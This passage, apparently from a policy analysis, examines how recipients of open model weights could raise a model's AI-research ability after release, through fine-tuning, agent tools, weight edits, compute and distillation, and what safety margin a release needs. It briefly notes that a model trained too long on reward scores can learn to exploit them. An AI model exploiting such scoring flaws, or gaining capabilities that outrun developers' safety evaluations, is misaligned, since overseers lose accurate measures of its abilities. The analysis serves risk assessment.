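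gpt-oss would most likely have caught up with o3 on some tests and remained below High. OpenAI would still have learned how many points a skilled recipient could add, and could have used that number when a later open model came closer to the threshold.

The imagined attacker is another weak point, because a budget of a few million dollars is generous for a terrorist group but small for an AI company. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that cost about $4 million, within the range Wallace and colleagues allowed for fine-tuning alone. The recipients who could do most with an automated researcher can afford far more, and many of them do know how to train a model from scratch.

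### Getting more from the same weights

Recipients can sometimes get better results from a model without changing it. The two gpt-oss models have three settings for how long they reason before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model solved 47.9% of the tasks at the lowest setting and 62.4% at the highest. The smaller model improved even more, from 37.4% to 60.7%. Access to a command line also raised the larger model's rating in programming competitions from 2,463 to 2,622.

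OpenAI could measure these gains before release because it had built the settings and tools itself, but it could not test agent software that nobody had written yet. It acknowledged that its scores on the hacking tests were probably lower limits, since better software and methods could raise them substantially.

How much a model gains from extra software or repeated attempts depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues found that extra software did little to improve hacking. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help either, because if a model usually gets a question wrong, its most common answer will usually be wrong too.

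Repeated attempts are more useful when a computer can check each one, as it often can in AI research. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster without anyone understanding the change. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a real improvement each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. In 12 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

Real attempts are less independent than this, since a model often repeats its mistakes. But the example shows why it matters how a developer counts success. OpenAI's main hacking score was the chance of solving a challenge within 12 attempts, but for SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench it reported the success rate of a single attempt. A recipient with plenty of chips would care more about the chance of success over many attempts.

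### Changing the weights after release

Two experiments from November 2026 show how an open model can improve after its release. Both used Qwen models from Alibaba, and in both an AI system rewrote some of the weights directly, without further training.

In the first, researchers at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra access to a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics. The small model kept repeating itself, and 93% of its answers on the MATH-500 benchmark reached the length limit. GPT-6 Astra traced this fault to a single direction in the model's internal activity and removed it by changing about 0.016% of the weights. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the small model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model also became much better at school mathematics and at following instructions.

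Finding this tiny change took GPT-6 Astra 80 programs and about 20 hours, including nearly five spent waiting for a service to come back online. The researchers did not show that this approach was cheaper or better than ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of the edited model and got a similar score, 49.5%. But a second, simpler edit by GPT-6 Astra scored only 13.8%, about the same as the best of 352 random changes. They also let the small model edit itself. Its best version scored 32.2%, though its edits showed little sign of understanding. It explained one edit with the unrelated sentence "The cost of one chair is $11," and it tended to change whichever part of the network appeared first in the list.

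Most of the improvement came from the outer program, which tested each edit and kept the successful ones. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, a random search with the same budget did as well as the model. So a recipient may be able to improve a faulty model by testing enough changes, even if the changes aren't chosen skillfully.

In the second experiment, a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, improved itself more deliberately (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave it its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a limited number of chances to run itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor.

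Again, the improvement came largely from answers that no longer ran out of space. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its proposed edit after finding too little evidence that the edit helped. Smaller versions of Qwen did much worse under the same conditions. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion versions damaged themselves.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tried repeating the process, with each edited model writing the next edit. After five generations, Qwen3.8-27B scored 77.75% on unseen mathematics problems, up from 76.30%. The experiments used different models and problems, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gains seem to shrink as the starting model gets better, since a model with an obvious fault has more to gain from a repair.

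These experiments tested relatively small models on mathematics problems with known answers, and none measured AI research. A model that stops repeating itself also hasn't necessarily learned to reason better. The experiments are therefore poor evidence that someone could turn a mediocre open model into an automated researcher by editing it.

They are better evidence of how a test can mislead. The smallest Qwen model solved one in 13 of the MATH-500 problems, then nearly half after a very small change to its weights. A developer who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could be made to do. Large companies are less likely to release a model with such an obvious fault, but long research tasks give a model many more chances to get stuck, repeat itself or stop too soon. If a model fails at research for those reasons, a small fix could greatly improve its performance.

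### Research tests in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had replaced its earlier tests with longer and more realistic ones. One earlier test had become too easy, and another contained some problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests.

| Test | Task | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find the causes of real faults in OpenAI's experiments, which took its researchers hours or days | Share of faults solved |
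| KernelGen 1P | Write efficient low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on one H100 | Share of the original training time removed |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open-weight model in five hours on one H100 | From 0 for no improvement to 1 for matching a finished version of the same model |
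| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank against a set of strong solutions |

GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, clearly more than its predecessor. The best human solution to the NanoGPT task cuts training time by 72%, making training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on this task too, but OpenAI cautions that tuning a small model doesn't show that a model can design and carry out the largest training runs.

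PostTrainBench Lite is especially relevant to open release because it measures how well one AI system can improve another. An agent with a high score could adapt an open model for a recipient who lacks the expertise. The gain would depend on the agent available at the time, which might be much better than any agent the developer could have used before release.

Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it did rate High for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the weaker GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section for the tests behind the High rating, so the company no longer treats self-improvement as a distant possibility. OpenAI has not published the weights of either model.

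Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI companies, has tried to measure the research ability of different developers' models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks contributed by about 60 researchers, ranging from choosing training data to making a finished model run faster. Each agent starts with a working solution and tries to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 means the theoretical best, which may be impossible to reach.

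GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of 13 models, at 29.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4. Agents made real progress on infrastructure and on the later stages of training, but no model averaged more than 6.2 on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Yi and Gosai attribute many of the failures to behaviour such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. Better agent software or fine-tuning might reduce some of these faults, so the low scores are less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one.

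OpenAI's figures and the leading scores on RSI Bench are for closed models, and the evidence about open models is less direct. Thinking Machines reported coding scores for Inkling, and Meta ran its April research tests on the original, closed Muse Spark. To compare a new open model with the best closed ones, its developer would also have to run it on the same research tasks.

### Why a score is not a rate of progress

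High is defined by a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, but a benchmark measures only its performance on a set of tasks. One obvious difficulty is that research consists of many kinds of work, and a model may speed up only some of them. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If debugging takes 30% of a research team's time and a model makes it ten times as fast, the team works only about 1.4 times as fast, and even instant debugging would hardly improve on that. If the model could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the team would work more than five times as fast. At 99%, it would work about nine times as fast.

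Research can speed up sharply when a model learns to do the last few tasks that required people, even if its average benchmark score barely changes. A developer that extrapolates from past scores could fail to predict the speedup.

Agents' ability is also uneven across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. An average of these results would be a poor guide to a particular laboratory's progress, because that depends on which tasks are holding it up.

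Then someone has to check the model's work. Take a fault that would cost a researcher ten hours, and a model that finds the cause 78% of the time. If checking its answer takes one hour, the expected cost is

1 + 0.22 × 10 = 3.2 hours

That is about a threefold gain. If checking takes four hours, the expected time is 6.2 hours and the gain falls to about 1.6-fold. The benchmark score is the same in both cases. Research ideas are often harder to check than faults, because the only convincing test may be a large experiment.

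The experiments also differ in size. RSI Bench gives an agent at most 12 hours of H100 time per task. The planned OpenRSI Index, a project with partners at several American universities, has sample tasks that need about 5,800 to 20,900 hours per run, roughly 500 to 1,700 times as much. An agent has to choose well before starting an experiment that large, because it can't try many bad ideas as it could in a small one. Good results on small tasks may therefore overstate how useful a model would be for frontier research.

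OpenAI's experience suggests the same caution. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research "intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

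A low score can't by itself rule out a substantial effect on research. GPT-6.2 Astra gets less than a third of the way to the theoretical best on RSI Bench, yet OpenAI rates it High. The score and the rating can be consistent, because a small improvement to a method that already works can be valuable, and a company can combine many such improvements.

OpenAI has also begun to use a broader measure, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the index alongside the self-improvement results. In November, a second OpenAI post titled *Research acceleration* (2026) listed the index, lines of code and numbers of experiments among the outputs of the company's research.

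This kind of index tracks the models a company produces over time, so it is closer to what people want to know about acceleration than a benchmark of separate tasks is. But a change shows up only after the company has built better models, and, as with Anthropic's similar index, AI assistance may not be the cause. The index also can't predict what a different company would achieve with the same weights. For that, a developer would need trials with outside research teams, which it could run through hosted access.

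### How much margin a release needs

Tests before release can still rule out research automation when a model is weak enough. If a fine-tuned version with good tools, many attempts and a generous budget can't do the simpler parts of research, the model is very unlikely to be able to automate a research programme. This conclusion becomes less reliable as models get closer to being able to automate research, because smaller oversights in testing could make it wrong.

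A developer could allow for this by requiring a safety margin. Suppose a score of 80 on some research test corresponds to High. The developer thinks that its measurement could be 3 points too low, that a skilled recipient could add 10 points through fine-tuning, and that better agent software could add another 10 while the model is still useful. It should release only models that score below 57 (80 − 3 − 10 − 10). If it already fine-tuned the model and used the best available software for the test, it can subtract less, but it still has to allow for later improvements.

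By this standard, gpt-oss was probably far enough below High in 2025, but current models are closer to it. If open models trail closed ones by about four months in research ability, as Epoch AI estimates for capability in general, an open model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could appear around March 2027. A developer could not then skip adversarial fine-tuning for research on the grounds that its model was far below High.

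The figures for later improvement are guesses, but developers could replace them with measurements. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss for research with late-2026 methods, give it current agent software and repeat the three tests from its original model card. The difference from the August 2025 scores would show how much a recipient could have improved the model in 15 months. Other developers could do the same with their older models before deciding how close to the threshold the next one may be.

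## How much do the weights give a recipient with little computing power?

Recipients of a model's published weights don't have to train it, but they still need computing power to run it (inference compute) and to test its research ideas (experiment compute). Inference compute determines how many automated researchers a recipient can have, while experiment compute determines how many ideas they can test and at what scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the two as separate bottlenecks, along with human labour and the computing power for training the final model.

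### Running the agents

Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, is a useful example because Meta published its dimensions. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Each active parameter needs roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 84 billion operations. This estimate leaves out the extra computation needed to refer back to earlier tokens in a long text.

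Memory usually runs out before arithmetic does. Meta's suggested desktop set-up is two Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes each, which leaves about 200 gigabytes free after loading the model. Each machine can read its memory at 1.2 terabytes a second. If each holds half of the model and they take turns, generating a token requires reading 42 gigabytes at that speed, so one agent gets at most 29 tokens a second, and fewer in practice. The pair could run about two agents at once, because each machine can work for one agent while the other machine works for the second.

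A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors does much better. Each processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the server has 312 gigabytes left after loading the weights. If each agent needs 3 gigabytes for the text it is working on, about 100 agents fit. Together they use nearly all of the model's parameters at every step, so to give each agent 30 tokens a second, the server must read 816 gigabytes of weights 30 times a second, or about 24 terabytes a second. It can read 38, because each processor reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is less than one of the eight processors can do.

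A cluster of 10,000 such chips is 1,250 servers, enough for about 125,000 agents. These agent counts could be several times too high or too low. Agents working on very long texts need more memory, while storing each weight in 4 bits would make room for more agents but somewhat reduce the quality of their work. An agent may also be less useful than a human researcher.

Running agents is fairly cheap. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month to run 100 agents around the clock. Someone who needs only a few agents can buy access from a company that hosts the model, or run a smaller model. Muse Glimmer fits on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026).

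### Testing their ideas

Large experiments cost far more. Suppose each chip performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about a third of an H200's theoretical maximum at 16-bit precision. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips then takes

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 3.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

At $3 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $24 million, assuming nothing goes wrong. The table uses the same speed per chip for smaller experiments. For the two Mac Studios, it uses an assumed combined speed of 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

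| Size of experiment (operations) | Two Mac Studios | One eight-chip server | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 12 days | 10 hours | 29 seconds |
| 10²¹ | 4 months | 4 days | 5 minutes |
| 10²³ | 32 years | 1.1 years | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 years | 113 years | 33 days |

In practice, nobody would spread a tiny experiment over 10,000 chips. The owner would run thousands of small experiments side by side.

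Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips. A group that fills its only server with 100 agents has no chips left to test their ideas. A group with ten servers could use one for agents and nine for experiments, which gives each agent 0.72 of a chip for experiments. A company with 10,000 chips that split them the same way would have the same ratio, but it could pool its experiment chips to run a single experiment 125 times as large as the ten-server group's largest.

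### How well labour replaces computing power

How much a recipient gains from cheap agents depends on whether extra labour can make up for experiments it lacks the computing power to run. A team with many good researchers might design its experiments more carefully and need fewer of them, or it might have all its chips in use and have to wait to run more.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, σ is roughly the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs will raise its computing power per worker. At zero, extra labour is worthless without extra computing power. Above 1, either input can largely replace the other. If labour *L* and experiment compute *K* have equal weights, the standard formula is

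research output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes √(K × L), which is Cotra's square-root model. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 2KL / (K + L). If we start with one unit of each, raising labour to 1,000 units raises output to 2,000 / 1,001, or about 2. More labour cannot push output above 2, because experiments have become the bottleneck.

| Elasticity | Output after a tenfold rise in labour | Output after a thousandfold rise |
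|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The ceiling of 2 depends on the two inputs starting in balance. Suppose a recipient has 100 units of computing power and one unit of labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same thousandfold rise in labour increases its output from about 2 to 182, a 92-fold gain. A low elasticity therefore limits the gain from a release for recipients who are short of chips, but does so much less for those who have chips and lack researchers.

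### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power.

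Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra labour is nearly useless without more of these large experiments.

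The two results differ because leading models grew so quickly. If a computing operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become 1,000 times larger, small experiments become ten times cheaper, but testing an idea near the frontier becomes 100 times more expensive. The same spending can therefore look like a switch to a cheaper input or like a company paying more for an input it can't do without.

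Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw computing power. If that were the right measure, taking the size of the leading models into account should not have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely.

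The data come from years of human hiring, so there is also little reason to expect the elasticity to stay constant through a thousandfold rise in labour. The early agents could fix wasteful experiments and might leave little for later ones to fix.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.61, but for how well one research task substitutes for another, and it deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment compute. Its estimate for inference is more useful. Judging by the prices of open-weight models, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. If a recipient kept up that pace on its own hardware, a server that runs 100 agents today would run about 1,000 equally good ones in two years.

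Those extra agents could look for further savings. With chips and human staff held fixed, the process became self-sustaining in 49% of the paper's simulations. That figure is too optimistic for a recipient with few chips, because the agents would still need chips to test their improvements.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the opposite approach and assume that algorithmic progress follows from investment in computing power. This assumption rules out runaway progress from software alone, and their model can't be used to test the assumption.

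### What small experiments can find

Knowing how often a small experiment is enough would settle much of this disagreement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines the experiments behind 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 processors. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model.

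The original experiments on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The server in the worked example could repeat them in about four hours.

This is good evidence that important ideas can come from small groups, but it understates the compute needed to find them. Barnett counted the experiments that researchers published, so the total leaves out most failures and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. If only one idea in 20 works, the search takes about 20 times as much compute as the successful experiment. The study also leaves out closed models and everything after pre-training, and it counts a minor adjustment and the Transformer equally, as one innovation each.

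The amount of computing needed for discovery is also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. One server would need 11 years to perform that many operations. Some of the growth may only reflect how much computing researchers had available, and people with fewer chips would probably find ways to test the same ideas with less.

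A more basic difficulty is that some methods help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the Transformer with the older LSTM design. With about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer matched an LSTM trained with six times as much computing power. The advantage grew to 28-fold with 10¹⁷ operations and to an estimated 91-fold at the scale of the original Transformer.

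This example is partly encouraging for small groups, because a sixfold gain would be obvious even in an experiment that runs for seconds on a desktop computer. A gain that starts at 10% is easier to miss. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university might reasonably dismiss the 10% gain as noise.

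Davidson nevertheless doubts that scale dependence will slow self-improving AI much. Companies probably measure their algorithmic gains from one model to the next, and their training runs grow only a few times larger between models. In an example with made-up numbers, a company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold on its new, larger model but would have measured 2.5-fold at the old size. The usual estimates therefore exaggerate algorithmic gains slightly.

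That argument works for a company that already trains at the frontier. A recipient with one server has several orders of magnitude less computing power, so it can't confirm which of its agents' ideas will matter at frontier scale. It may do best to use methods that larger companies have already tested and published, which would make it a capable follower. It could also sell or publish its own promising ideas for someone with more computing power to test.

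### Cheaper training and the cost of discovery

Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the final training run may be within reach of more organisations than outsiders had thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

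A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11 months on the 10,000-chip cluster, or 33 days on one with 100,000 chips. Anthropic wrote "most", so the figure is compatible with larger runs for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, as a commenter in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of progress across the industry in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, then separated the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, where three of the five researchers work, they found that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year.

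At that rate, a university with 56 available chips would need 16 years to reproduce this year's 10²⁵-operation model with this year's methods, but only about five months with the methods of two years from now, though the leading models would also have advanced by then.

Other estimates vary widely. An older one found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold annual fall, looking only at the models that reached each level with the least compute and including the later stages of training. This estimate is more relevant to a follower because it measures the compute needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

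But these figures measure how much a new method saves once someone has found it, not how many experiments it took to find. The companies that did most of the searching had large and growing supplies of chips. The views of Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, are less encouraging for small recipients than the headline figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks AI may speed up progress by taking over algorithm research, even without much larger training runs, but that computing power will remain an important basis for AI development.

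Recipients of open weights have one shortcut, which is to skip pre-training. Kaplan's data show how much a model can gain from the reinforcement learning that follows. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. Radar Digital cautions that the companies used different text to measure pre-training and that the settings for the capability tests varied.

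Someone with the weights of Muse Spark Open can therefore start at the stage where those gains occurred, and PyTorch already provides the software. Kaplan's comparison doesn't show that this stage takes little compute, and each of the model's many attempts at a task uses inference compute. But a recipient can try it on a narrow subject with a modest amount of compute, which wouldn't be enough to pre-train a model of this size.

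### What each recipient gains

The model can roughly compare recipients if they are all measured on the same scale. The table below assumes that 20 chips balance one researcher, that an agent is as good as a human researcher, and that nobody had a useful automated researcher before the release. The university uses one of its eight servers for agents, and the other recipients use a tenth of their chips. The numbers of chips and researchers are also invented. Treating agents as equal to researchers overstates the ability of Muse Spark Open, so the table is closer to a forecast for a later AI model.

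| Recipient | Chips | Researchers | Agents | Gain in research output, σ = 0.5 | Gain, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 64 | 20 | 100 | None | 2.3 times |
| Start-up | 1,000 | 50 | 1,250 | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Rival laboratory | 100,000 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 5 times | 11 times |
| State with many chips and few researchers | 100,000 | 100 | 125,000 | 44 times | 34 times |

**A hobbyist** with two Mac Studios can run one or two agents, which occupy the machines that would otherwise run experiments. The agents are useful for programming, learning and small projects such as adapting a model to an unusual task, but they add almost nothing to frontier research. A hobbyist can still have a good idea that a laboratory later tests at scale, though a hosted model would help with that just as much.

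**A university** gains mostly where experiments are small or where researchers spend their time on work such as writing code, reading papers or examining how a model works inside, rather than waiting for chips. Safety and interpretability research often fits that description. The group in the table already has more ideas for new pre-training methods than it can test, so at the lower elasticity the 100 agents don't help at all. It would gain more from a grant for computing power than from better weights.

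**A start-up** with 1,000 chips can do substantial post-training. It can specialise the model for AI research, sell the result and use the revenue to buy more chips. It probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch on its own, because a 10²⁵-operation run would take about a year on the 900 chips that aren't running agents. A start-up that can raise the $24 million for a single rented run is in a better position, but it has to get that run right with much less testing than a large company would do.

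**A rival laboratory** has enough chips to make use of the automated researchers. After setting aside a tenth of its chips to run them, it could finish a 10²⁵-operation run in under four days and test ideas at a scale that hobbyists, universities and start-ups can't reach. Its gain depends heavily on the model it already has. If its own automated researcher were half as useful and cost the same to run, the release would raise its output by only 3% to 41%. The developer's closest competitors would therefore gain much less than the figures in the table.

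**A state** could be anywhere in the table. One with few chips would gain about as much as a start-up, though it could take over privately owned clusters in its territory. One that has bought many chips but hasn't attracted the researchers to use them would gain the most, because the release supplies the input it lacks. The 34- and 44-fold figures are probably too high, because a hundred people would struggle to keep 100,000 chips running and to judge the work of 125,000 agents. But the direction of the effect is the same at both elasticities.

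Anthropic's figures also make a secret government project look easier. Another commenter in the backslashN thread makes this point about Plan A, a proposal under which countries would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model takes less computing power than the planners assumed, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of its earlier suggestion. A government with 10,000 undeclared chips could perform that many operations in about a month, and open weights would give it the agents to plan the training run.

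## How distillation and synthetic data spread an open model's capability

An open release can help people who never run the released model, because others can distill it by training a new model (the student) on the outputs of the released one (the teacher). Closed models can also be teachers, but using an open one involves no usage limits, monitoring or risk of losing account access.

### Ways to pass on an ability

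| Method | With paid access | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Train the student on the teacher's answers or reasoning | Possible within usage limits, though many providers hide the full reasoning | Full reasoning, in any quantity |
| Match the teacher's output probabilities | At most the probabilities of a few likely tokens | The probability of every possible token |
| Have the teacher invent training tasks as well as solve them | Possible within usage limits | No limits, and several models can write one answer together |
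| Use the teacher to grade the student | Possible within usage limits | Possible, and the user can retrain the grader |
| Fine-tune or merge copies | Only what the developer's service offers | Any change |

In the simplest method, the student's developer collects worked solutions from the teacher, discards the wrong ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token at a time.

Each worked solution contains only the tokens the teacher happened to choose. The teacher's weights also provide the probabilities of all the tokens it could have chosen. Suppose a sentence begins "Training diverged because the learning rate was too". The teacher gives "high" a probability of 0.90, "large" 0.08 and "low" 0.02, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. A standard measure of the difference is

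Σ p × ln(p/q) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.30) ≈ 0.29

where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Training pushes this number towards zero. The student learns that "large" would also have been acceptable and that "low" is probably wrong, which it could not learn from a single written answer. The method also works on text the student wrote itself, so the teacher can correct the student's own mistakes token by token. It works best when both models divide text into the same tokens.

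Synthetic data can come from several teachers at once. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), researchers had open models from several families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron, take turns writing each solution. Each model wrote up to 1,024 tokens, and the next continued from where it stopped. A program then checked the final answers and kept only the correct solutions.

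The student's developer may not need to run a teacher, because anyone can download solutions that teachers have already generated. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) published 33 datasets from 11 teachers. Each dataset has solutions to 5,000 problems, for a total of 165,000 worked solutions.

A teacher model can also judge answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers to general questions. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model, which scored answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. For AI research, running the code is often a better test of an answer than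 asking another model.

Someone with the weights can also modify the teacher model directly instead of training a student model. A participant in *Output derivatives clause*, a thread on an open-source licensing mailing list, gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 without saying so. Developers can also merge two fine-tuned copies of the same model, for example by averaging their weights. If one copy is good at writing training code and the other at finding faults in it, the merged model may keep much of both skills.

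### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best-known case of distillation from an open model. The company had first used reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then used about 800,000 training samples from R1, which had 671 billion parameters, to fine-tune six existing Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. It published those models as well.

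DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that this model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, while the distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives averages across several benchmarks of 71.55 for distillation and 58.45 for reinforcement learning alone. In a similar comparison on a 24-billion-parameter model, the French company Mistral found a much smaller advantage for distillation, 60.71 against 58.91.

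*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that small models can carry out good reasoning strategies but have trouble discovering them. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it had 16 attempts at the problem, the number DeepSeek used per question in R1's reinforcement learning, it would have about a 0.16% chance of finding a success to learn from. A teacher model that can solve the problem provides a successful example immediately.

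Distillation can work with relatively few examples if the student model already has most of the necessary ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 920 of R1's solutions and compared it with versions that other teams had trained only by reinforcement learning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Training samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
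| Original | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% |

The 920 problems came from earlier AIME competitions, so the training was unusually close to two of the three tests. Before this training, the student could already solve 46.9% of the 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts, so the teacher's examples partly made an existing ability more reliable. But that figure rose to 82.7% afterward, so the student seems to have gained some new ability as well.

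### What students fail to learn

Smaller student models need more examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's official student models with Qwen models trained on about 1,000 curated solutions.

| Student size and training set | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 43% | 7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek's 800,000 | 82% | 40% |
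| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 87% | 37% |
| 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's 800,000 | 91% | 83% |

The small dataset was enough for the large student to do well on MATH, an easier test, but not on the AIME. Some of the differences may arise because DeepSeek did not always start with the same versions of Qwen. Solving one more problem can also raise a model's AIME score by several points.

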